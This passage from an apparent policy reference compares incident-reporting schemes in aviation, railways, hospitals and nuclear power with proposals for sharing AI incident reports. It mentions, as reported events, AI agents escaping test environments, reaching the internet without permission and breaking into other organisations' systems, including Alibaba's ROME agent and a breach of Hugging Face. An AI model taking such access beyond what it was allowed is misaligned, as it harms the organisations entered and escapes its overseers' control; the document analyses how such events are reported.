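Competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals to agree on prices, divide up customers or jointly limit output, even for the sake of safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint pollution-control programme to delay the equipment it was supposed to develop, and the companies settled that year. AI developers could run into similar trouble. If five of them discuss an incident and agree to postpone their next products, they have jointly limited output, even if the delay is sensible.

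The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, says in its issue brief on information sharing that its members needed a legal and technical framework before they could carry out their sharing agreement. The framework had to let them exchange information candidly while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. The Forum adds that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and that uncertainty about what the law allows can also undermine it. The brief gives no example of a report that competition law stopped, so it is better evidence that the companies' lawyers are cautious than that warnings have been lost.

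In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, addressed a similar problem when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Most of the information another developer needs from an AI incident report is similar. Companies would face less antitrust risk if an intermediary removed commercial details such as launch dates, and if each company then decided independently what to do about its own products. However, the 2014 statement does not cover AI incidents that involve no attack, so the Forum's request for clearer rules seems fair.

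Competition law also has little to do with notifying a victim. Services Australia doesn't compete with OpenAI, so antitrust cannot explain why OpenAI took four weeks to write to it.

### Reputation and investors

Small companies have the most reason to fear bad publicity. A young biotechnology firm may depend on venture capital until it has a product to sell. When BIO opposed an FDA plan to publish more information about gene-therapy trials, it argued that such firms are "particularly sensitive" to bad news. Investors may leave before anyone has found the cause of an incident, and they may leave the whole field. An analyst quoted in Citeline's *Gene Therapy Safety Issues Reflect Pushing Of The Scientific Envelope* says that prominent safety problems have dampened investors' enthusiasm for gene therapy in general. Large companies also worry about their reputations. According to the National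 Law Review, 38 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 mention reputation as a risk of AI, more than mention any other AI risk.

A company that reports its incidents can also look worse than one that keeps quiet about them. If one developer discloses four incidents and its rival discloses none, a casual reader will probably think the rival is safer. An experienced investor may draw the opposite conclusion, and there is some evidence that disclosure can limit the damage to a company when an incident occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the type of risk involved. It also cites a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

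American securities law already requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often this requirement brings an AI incident to light in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, with 21 listed American companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed in the 12 months after it.

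Chincholikar and Chawla found substantive disclosure of only seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3 percent. In four cases the filing identified the incident itself, and in three it mentioned only a legal consequence. For another 278 incidents, the companies included general language about AI risk, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the kind of harm. The remaining 22 had no related disclosure.

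The disclosures tended to follow large losses or formal legal action. One incident had cost the property firm Zillow about $304 million, and another had cost General Motors' robotaxi business Cruise about $478 million. More severe incidents did not appear to get more disclosure, but seven cases are too few to establish this.

The low figure does not show that the companies broke the law, since most of the incidents may have been immaterial to investors. It also does not measure how many incidents companies keep secret, because the database includes only incidents that attracted publicity. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 238 of the 307 cases. The study left out 243 incidents at private companies and another 400 in which it could not match the organisation with enough confidence. Within the chosen sample, the result is fairly robust. The share without substantive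 disclosure stayed between 92.5 and 99 percent when Chincholikar and Chawla tried other time windows, left out the companies with the most incidents and made several other changes.

Allmendinger and colleagues reached a compatible result with a larger sample and a more lenient test. They asked only whether a company had disclosed the same type of risk, not the incident itself. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the event or in its next filing. Filings disclosed the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. The study is a preprint, and AI models did most of the classification, although they agreed closely with a human on the samples the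 researchers checked.

The companies probably left these incidents out because an event can seriously harm a person without visibly affecting the profits of a company the size of Alphabet. They had no secret to protect, since the incidents were already public. Investors can be expected to apply only limited pressure when harm doesn't visibly affect profits. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes a dedicated entry for AI incidents in the reports that companies file after important events. This would make the disclosures easier to find, but it would probably leave out most near misses because the test is still what matters to investors.

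### Whose interest a reason serves

Some reasons for holding back a report protect the public, such as keeping attackers from learning how to cause harm or preventing a bad rule based on a single misunderstood event. Others protect the company from embarrassment, compensation claims or a fall in its share price. Trade secrets and competition law are harder to classify. The public benefits when companies can profit from their inventions and have to compete with one another, but each company also benefits from having a respectable reason to withhold a report.

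Companies usually give the public reason even when the private one also applies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends precise definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and sharing arrangements that don't trigger a duty to report to regulators. Each has a sound argument behind it; for example, people talk less freely if every remark may become a regulatory filing. Each would also reduce what the Forum's members have to tell the authorities. Outsiders cannot tell from the recommendations how much each consideration influenced the members, and the members may not know themselves.

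A developer's reason for withholding a report can be checked against who was kept uninformed and for how long. The security argument applies to the public and untrusted recipients, and is much weaker once the affected organisations have fixed the flaw. The argument about hasty rules is a reason to be careful about what regulators conclude from a report, but it doesn't apply to a rival's engineers, who cannot make rules. If a developer keeps an incident from everyone for months, including the organisation whose system its agent entered, neither argument justifies the delay. The developer may have been slow or protecting itself.

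The objections to the NIH's gene-therapy rules only partly pass the same check. Some commenters feared that raw reports would mislead the public, because most of the deaths and illnesses came from the patients' diseases. The NIH accepted this as a reason to have experts interpret the reports before publication, but on its face it doesn't justify keeping them from the NIH. However, the NIH was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and its working group warned that anyone might obtain the raw data that way. The objectors therefore had some reason to worry about sending reports to the NIH, even if it handled every report with care.

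## Protecting those who report

The companies that objected to the NIH's gene-therapy rules had some reason to doubt that the agency could keep a report secret. But secrecy is only one of four protections someone reporting an incident might want, and people often confuse the four.

Confidentiality means the organisation receiving a report knows who sent it but does not tell anyone. With anonymity, even that organisation does not know. Legal privilege keeps a report out of court, even if everyone knows who wrote it. Immunity means the authorities do not punish the reported act, even if they could prove it from other evidence.

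Suppose an engineer reports that she left a test environment connected to the internet and an agent escaped. Even if her report is confidential, her employer can find the mistake in its own logs and fire her. If she reports anonymously, nobody can call her to ask which setting she changed. If the agent broke into another company, privilege stops that company's lawyers from using her report, but they can still question her under oath. Immunity from a regulator's fine does not prevent the other company from suing.

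Few schemes offer true anonymity. Draugnet, a platform for reporting cyber threats, tries to by letting people report without an account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intel Pros and Hobbyists Can Now Report Threats Anonymously*. The sender gets a token, a random string of characters, and can use it to add to the report later. Trey Darley, one of Draugnet's creators, says that nothing online is perfectly anonymous and that the platform cannot rule out false or malicious reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers confidentiality instead of anonymity, so its staff can call people back.

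### One report's path through NASA

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975, a few months after the crash of TWA 514. On an early form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident if someone reported it within five days. But people had to send the form to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. In August 1975 it agreed that NASA, which does not regulate airlines, would receive and analyse the reports. NASA started work in April 1976.

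In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who also flies, describes a report he made to NASA after briefly flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he was cleared to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear. Nothing else happened.

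A person reporting an aviation incident fills in a form, on paper or online, with their name and contact details in a strip at the top. To qualify for the FAA's protection against penalties, they must send the form within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of the violation or should have.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort the report, decide how much more work it deserves, and combine it with any others about the same event. One of them may call the reporter. In this case, the analyst would probably ask exactly which words he heard.

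NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the reporter and keeps no copy. The staff delete anything else that might identify the people involved. For reports that go into the database, they check the coding and then destroy the paper and electronic originals. After that, even a court order could not obtain the reporter's name from NASA, because its files no longer contain it. The returned strip is the reporter's only proof that he filed. If the FAA learns of the violation from the controller and opens a case, he has to produce the strip, because NASA will not tell the FAA who reported. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out these rules, NASA has never breached the scheme's confidentiality.

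If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without the reporter's name, to whoever can fix it. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. NASA discusses some of these alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. It cannot order anyone to act. In 2023 it passed on a complaint about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another notice concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and an FAA office said it would correct them. NASA chose these examples to show the system's successes, so they may not be typical.

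Reports that analysts select for full study go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter reprints some of them. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the reports are true.

In April 2026, NASA received 9,881 reports and issued 52 alerts, or one for every 190 reports, according to the June issue of its newsletter, *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent about half of the reports, controllers sent 347, and mechanics sent 281. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It puts the usual monthly intake at over 10,000, although its own table shows 8,846 for February. In the early days, the average was about 400 a month.

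### What the FAA waives

The FAA treats a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that showed a lack of competence or qualification.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
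- He can prove that he sent the report within ten days.

People who report accidents or crimes to NASA lose confidentiality. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names attached. It tells people not to send it such reports.

This exclusion leaves out the most harmful events, but it probably doesn't reduce learning much. The NTSB investigates accidents anyway, and crews who survive one often have too much to lose by being frank. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that the consequences of admitting an error frequently make the facts harder to establish. After a near miss, the crew are alive to describe what happened and have less to fear from doing so.

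A separate regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA can still act on radar data or a controller's complaint, in which case the waiver covers the pilot. Neither rule mentions private lawsuits. The scheme probably works without a court privilege because NASA destroys the identifying records and people rarely sue over an event that hurt nobody.

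The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline its own pilot. Many airlines therefore run programmes like those described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), in which employees report safety problems and the airline agrees to respond with corrective action such as training. The FAA's *Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2003) protects information the agency receives through these programmes from public disclosure, but courts have disagreed about whether the reports are privileged. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for American Airlines pilots' reports, in a lawsuit over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one for Comair pilots' reports, in a lawsuit over a crash at Lexington.

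### Why the counts give no rates

The number of reports NASA receives about a problem depends on how often the problem occurs and how often people report it. NASA sees only the combined result. If reports of near collisions at an airport rise from 50 to 100 a year, the number of near collisions may have doubled, or pilots may have become twice as likely to report them.

People's willingness to report varies for reasons that have little to do with safety. Fear of suspension gives a pilot an incentive to report that a passing witness doesn't have. The FAA also mentions that reporting depends on whether people know about the scheme and how serious they think an event was. It advises against using the reports to determine trends or distributions, although they can be very effective for identifying hazards.

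The number of incident reports can change for reasons other than safety. In 2010 and 2011, after the FAA launched a new programme for air traffic controllers, their share of the reports NASA received each year rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. It is very unlikely that controllers had become that much more careless. Between 2019 and 2020, total reports fell from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

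NASA tried to measure incident rates, which voluntary reports don't provide, by surveying more than 29,000 pilots from April 2001 to December 2004. It asked how many hours they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, since dividing incidents by hours would give a rate. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council found such serious deficiencies in the survey's design that it advised against using the data for rates or trends.

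The rate of incidents often doesn't matter when a hazard can be fixed. One credible report of a misleading sign, for example, is enough reason to check it.

### The railways' close-call scheme

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, adapted the aviation model for its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which began as a trial in 2007. Workers send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. According to the FRA, a team from the unions, management and the regulator then looks for causes at each railway and proposes corrections. The railway also agrees not to discipline workers for the close calls they report, a protection from employers that the FAA's waiver does not give pilots.

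The FRA sponsored a 12-year evaluation of four sites, at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) asked what a railway needs to run the scheme as planned, whether the scheme improves safety, and what keeps it going after a trial. They interviewed participants, surveyed workers at the beginning and end, and examined company records.

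Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two. Safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that affect safety at work, improved at all four sites. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41 percent. At another, derailments fell by 30 percent and injuries among transport staff by 18 percent when workers used the scheme heavily.

These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the scheme caused the improvements. Railways that volunteer for a trial may already be trying to become safer, and much else can change in 12 years. Workers may also report most when managers are promoting safety in other ways. The regulator paid for both the scheme and the evaluation. Still, the study measured derailments and injuries directly, which NASA's aviation reports cannot do.

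Wei and Heim cite a 2022 count by Congress's auditors, which found that only 23 of about 800 American railways took part, and note that some had left because they thought the scheme ineffective. In March 2023, a month after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, all the largest freight railways committed to joining. They then argued with the unions over whether they could punish workers who repeatedly used the scheme to report the same kind of violation, as the railways wanted. Norfolk Southern, the first of the large railways to take part after that commitment, did not start until January 2024.

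The railways' concern was reasonable, since a careless worker could report every lapse and never face consequences. The FAA's waiver has a limit too, but it depends on violations the FAA has found, so a pilot doesn't use it up by filing reports. A limit on reports would give a conductor a reason to stop after the first one. If he misses the same signal three times, the signal may be hard to see, and the third report would be the strongest evidence of that. SMART Union's *Confidential close call reporting proving worth* defends the scheme on the ground that railway workers do not make mistakes intentionally.

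The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial reporting scheme for engineers and conductors at three terminals of one large freight railway. Despite a written promise, workers doubted that the scheme would keep their names secret or protect them from discipline, and many of their reports lacked detail. Members of the review teams partly blamed the trial's planned length of 12 months, because the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators collected their data in the first nine months, so they may have missed later gains in trust.

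Sharing lessons was also a problem in the trial. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended the change to them.

### Privilege in American hospitals

Doctors have more reason than pilots to worry about lawsuits, because medical errors often injure someone. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. People may not do what they say in a survey, but Congress had acted on the same idea.

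The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to patient safety organisations. These are outside bodies, listed by the US Department of Health and Human Services, that study errors and can compare cases from many hospitals. The Act makes the material privileged, so a court cannot order a hospital to produce it, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The material is also confidential, and anyone who discloses it improperly may face a fine.

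The privilege does not cover a patient's medical records, bills or other original documents. The Act also does not give anyone immunity, so an injured patient can still sue, using the medical records and staff testimony.

Most court disputes have concerned documents that serve two purposes. Many states require hospitals to record or report serious errors, and a hospital may use the same form for the state and for its patient safety organisation. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court decided that the privilege did not cover an incident report that state rules required. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court allowed hospitals to keep such reports in the protected system if they met the state's requirements in another way.

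Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override this right. But in 2024, in a case about the Florida company BayCare, a federal appeals court held that a document can be privileged even if it was not created solely for a patient safety organisation. State and federal courts may therefore disagree about whether a Florida hospital's report is privileged. This uncertainty weakens the protection, because a nurse has to decide whether to write an honest report long before any judge rules on it.

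### From pilots to companies

The aviation scheme mainly protects individuals who made a mistake. An AI scheme would often protect companies, and there are good reasons to treat them differently. A pilot whose penalty is waived still has a strong incentive to fly safely, because his own life is at risk. If a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's computers, most of the harm falls on that organisation. The developer may have little financial reason to prevent the next break-in unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

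The rail union argues that workers do not err on purpose. This applies to an engineer who mistypes a setting, but less well to a company that decides to run a test with its usual safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

In a comment on Accascina's article in August 2026, reader Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after that summer's breaches. He adds that the public knew nothing about such events until the companies chose to speak. One of his examples is ROME, an agent Alibaba was training. The team first treated its escape as an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Alibaba then reported it as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

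Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything. Immunity is worth more when a mistake is likely to be discovered anyway. If a pilot thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the FAA will learn of his mistake, and a suspension would cost him $10,000, the waiver is worth $2,000 to him. If a regulator has a 1 percent chance of discovering an incident in a developer's logs, a waiver of a $1 million fine is worth only $10,000, which may not even pay for the lawyers who review the report. So immunity might attract few reports unless the regulator can also find incidents itself.

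Accascina replied that the SAFE plan, the Linux Foundation's draft for a confidential exchange, would at least offer a common system of record in place of none. A better answer to the worry about immunity is that the FAA's bargain is much narrower than many people assume. Applied to the AI incidents of 2026, its conditions would exclude many of the serious ones:

- The Hugging Face breach would probably fail because it harmed an outside company, which makes it more like an accident than a near miss. Breaking into a computer system can also be a crime.
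- The Medicare breach would fail the time limit, because OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about four weeks after documenting it.
- The false tip to the Philadelphia police might qualify. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it, but a regulator could argue that the company should have found it sooner.

The five-year condition would need to change. A company that runs millions of tasks could lose its protection for years after a single violation, and would have less reason to report the next one. A fairer limit might deny the waiver to a company that reports a fault it had claimed to have fixed. GovAI's proposed safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise companies for reports made under stated conditions, would need similar limits.

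Engineers at AI companies need protection too. The railways' reporting scheme is a closer model for them than NASA's, because conductors, like AI engineers, have most to fear from their employer. Immunity for the company would not help an engineer who loses her job for reporting that her managers ignored an alert. In the rail scheme, unions sit on the review teams and can object to the terms. Wei and Heim note that unions also help to run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes but are almost absent from the AI industry. A statute or an employment contract would have to protect engineers instead.

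### What victims need from a protected report

An organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know what the agent read, copied or changed, and it may want compensation. A privilege that covered the developer's whole report would make both the information and the compensation harder to get.

The usual reply is to protect only the analysis and leave the facts open to the courts, as the patient safety law does. In the earlier example, an agent sent 40 requests to a hospital's appointment server. The hospital's lawyers could obtain the server logs, the agent's instructions and transcript, and the record of when staff first saw an alert, but not the engineers' later discussion of why the list of permitted websites was wrong and what they should have done.

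This is a sensible compromise, but facts and analysis often appear in the same sentence. "We dismissed the first alert because the monitor had been wrong all week" states two facts and an explanation. A workable rule would let a court obtain a fact from its original source even if a protected report repeats it. Privilege could also follow the stages of reporting described earlier, covering the later account of causes but not the first notice or the factual report.

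People harmed by AI are also worse placed than patients to obtain evidence. Another doctor can examine a patient's injuries, but nearly all the evidence of what an AI agent did may be on the developer's computers. NASA can safely destroy a pilot's original report because radar recordings and other witnesses exist elsewhere. A platform for AI reports could safely destroy its own copies only if the law required the developer to preserve the logs. Even then, a small organisation may not be able to afford experts to interpret them.

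Future victims have a stake in what other developers learn from the report. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential while making the lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, reviewable and temporary. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication is safe.

### Why removing names fails in a small industry

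NASA can protect a reporter's identity because so many people could have sent the report. Its June 2026 newsletter includes a first officer's account of an MD-11 jet's autopilot pitching the nose down just before landing. NASA replaced the airport's name with "ZZZ" but left the aircraft type, without which the report would be of little use. Only a few cargo airlines have flown the MD-11 in recent years, so a reader could narrow down the airline, but it would be much harder to identify one pilot among all those who flew the type.

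If a report could have come from any of five AI developers, a reader who guesses at random has a 20 percent chance of naming the right one. If the reader works for one of the five and knows their own company didn't file it, the chance is 25 percent. Each further detail removes more candidates. If the report mentions an outside testing contractor, and only two of the remaining four companies use one, the chance rises to 50 percent. If one of those two publicly paused its tests that month, the reader knows which company filed the report.

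If each yes-or-no detail in a report rules out half the remaining candidates, it takes about 17 details to single out one person among 100,000, but at most three to single out one company among five. The evaluation of the rail scheme had a similar problem. It labels its results "Site 1" to "Site 4" but names all four railways, so anyone who knows the railways well has a good chance of matching them to the labels.

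Publishing only totals can also fail to protect those who report. If a platform announces that its five members reported two incidents this quarter, a member that sent one of them knows the other probably came from one of four rivals. The organisation that an agent broke into may recognise the event from its date alone, and may already have described it in public.

The details that identify a company are often the ones that make a report useful. A developer who reads only that "an agent escaped from a test environment" can't identify the company, but also doesn't know what to check. Adding that the agent reached the internet through the server that supplies software packages would show engineers where to look, but might also reveal whose test it was. A platform could hide the source better by waiting until several similar reports had arrived, but the warning would come later.

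A platform could sometimes publish a recommended test without describing the incident behind it, for example by advising every developer to check whether its package server can reach the internet. It could also accept reports from the many businesses that use AI agents, so that each report could have come from more organizations. If a report has to describe the incident, the platform should warn the sender that its rivals will probably work out who sent it. For such cases, members would need to agree in advance not to use what they learn in advertising, lawsuits or complaints to a regulator, though they could still warn anyone in danger.

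## What makes a platform neutral

Companies will want to know who holds the reports and makes members keep promises like these. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, proposes that its planned exchange for AI incident reports operate neutrally, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. Outsiders can't check such a promise directly, but they can check several facts that bear on it.

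### Six questions for a receiving body

No published standard covers the neutrality of these bodies. The following list is this reference's own.

1. Can it punish the sender? The FAA handed its reporting programme to NASA because pilots would not confide in an agency that could suspend their licences.
2. Does it compete with the sender, or sell anything? A security company that reads about a breach learns which organisations may need its products.
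3. Who controls publication? If the sender does, embarrassing lessons may stay private. If a stranger does, people may not send much.
4. Who pays for it, and who can close it? In April 2025 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, warned that its federal contract for the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities would lapse the next day. The government extended it at the last moment.
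5. Who may join or send a report? A warning shared only among members doesn't reach a developer outside.
6. Can its staff understand the reports? This has more to do with usefulness than fairness, but people stop writing to an organisation that cannot tell a serious report from a trivial one.

It is hard to do well on all six. An organisation with no power over senders can do little to make them answer follow-up questions, and one whose staff understand reactors or AI models has often hired those staff from the companies that send the reports.

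The table gives short answers for six existing bodies. Some of the answers are judgements that another reader might dispute.

| Body | Can it punish? | Does it compete or sell? | Who controls publication? | Who pays? | Who may take part? | Can it understand reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation scheme | No | No | NASA | The FAA | Anyone in aviation | Yes, through pilots, controllers and mechanics |
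| INPO (nuclear power) | Not by law, but its grades affect insurance | No | INPO, which publishes very little | Member utilities | Companies that run US reactors | Yes, through engineers, some on loan from members |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | No | No, but its partners include security vendors | MITRE, for members only | MITRE and its partners | Organisations that submit an incident | Yes, for attacks |
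| Frontier Model Forum | No | Its members compete | The members | The members | Six companies | Yes, through members' own specialists |
| NIST and NSA centres | Not themselves | No | The agencies, within the law on public records | The US government | Mainly American developers | Probably |
| AI Incident Database | Only through publicity | No | Its editors | Donors | Anyone | Only as far as public accounts allow |

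NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does best on neutrality, although the FAA funds it and could close it by withdrawing the money. The FAA has kept paying for fifty years, probably because it also finds the reports useful.

### INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that a closed industry club can be effective. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and operating mistakes to INPO, whose staff look for events that could happen elsewhere and send the other plants written recommendations.

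Before the accident, nobody at Babcock & Wilcox had to act on an engineer's warning. INPO addresses this problem by visiting each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks there, watching people work and checking whether the plant has carried out earlier recommendations. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a reactor, but a bad grade has consequences. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's results. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The book's title refers to a belief that spread through the industry after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

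Rees argues that INPO's private criticism carries weight partly because the NRC may step in if a company ignores it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect before the NRC shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

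INPO does not publish its grades, its evaluations of individual plants or most of its reports on events. NRC staff may read the plant evaluations, but people who live near a reactor can read only what the NRC publishes. A group connected with the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued for event reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO did not customarily release such material to the public.

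INPO's secrecy makes it hard to judge how much it has achieved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year at a typical American reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but the NRC had also tightened its rules and operators had gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 event foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO's visits and the NRC's inspections had both missed the damage.

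AI developers would find the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. When it was founded in 1979, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost no customers by helping another utility's plant. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but it thought oil companies would find candour harder because they compete and guard their technology. It also thought the industry's existing association could not credibly run such an institute because it lobbied for the same companies. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation.

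### MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum

MITRE launched its AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations that submit an incident may in return see protected, anonymised data about other organisations' incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*. MITRE requires few fields to make submission easier. Its collaborators include CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the network security company Cato Networks.

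The entry condition discourages companies from receiving warnings without sharing any. It also excludes new developers that have had no incidents and may need the warnings most. MITRE's stated aim was to collect data on how people attack AI systems "in the wild". An agent that breaks into another company's computers without an attacker's help doesn't fit that aim very well.

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is much smaller. Its participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, they share three kinds of information, which the Forum's issue brief lists:

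- flaws that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, evaluations and response plans. If a company learns from a report that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into computers, it may test its own models for the same ability but may not use that information to plan a competing product. The Forum would find it hard to detect a breach, since the same people may work on both safety and products.

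The Forum kept the categories narrow so that the specialists who receive a report can act on it. It's uncertain whether an agent's escape through a badly configured test environment would qualify. Autonomy is on the list, but the fault may lie in the equipment around the model, and the examples of flaws all concern the model itself.

The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at its members. It gives no examples, so outsiders cannot assess the claim, and the events of 2026 raise some doubt about it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, and OpenAI staff had seen agents using the internet without permission by about late May. Yet Anthropic seems to have searched its own records only after OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately without anyone seeing the relevance, or its staff may not have thought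 the behaviour fitted a category. Either way, the public statement seems to have had more effect than the private exchange.

The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and to look into sharing with governments.

### Government centres and the public database

The two American centres that invite reports of control incidents, at NIST and the NSA, cannot fine a developer, but they are part of a government that can, and a company's lawyers will ask who else may see a report. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence by breaking into computer systems, so it could use a report of an unrepaired flaw for purposes other than safety. A Chinese developer is unlikely to send it reports, and a European one might hesitate.

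The developers also helped shape the request. The Vanguard USA reports that members of a NIST group called Task Group 8 gave feedback on the practices. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents. Their involvement probably made the practices more workable, and it gave the companies some influence over what the government asks them to disclose. NIST also plans a wider "community of interest" in which people from industry, universities and civil society would share lessons from incidents.

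Unlike INPO, the AI Incident Database lets anyone submit a case and read the results. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Recent entries covered a transcription tool that added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record, and several police officers who had used a licence-plate system to follow women. The database is independent of the companies, but most of its entries come from press reports and can contain only what somebody has made public. Some also arrive late. One of the police cases listed that September had led to an arrest in October 2022.

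Public accounts of AI agents' misbehaviour leave out much of what an engineer would want to know. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. Only 24 percent had a fully disclosed root cause, and only 12 percent identified the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Even a carefully edited public database can't make up for those omissions.

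### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect the missing details in confidence. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and about two dozen organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance six days later. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. The Linux Foundation published the draft of SAFE for comment that day. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

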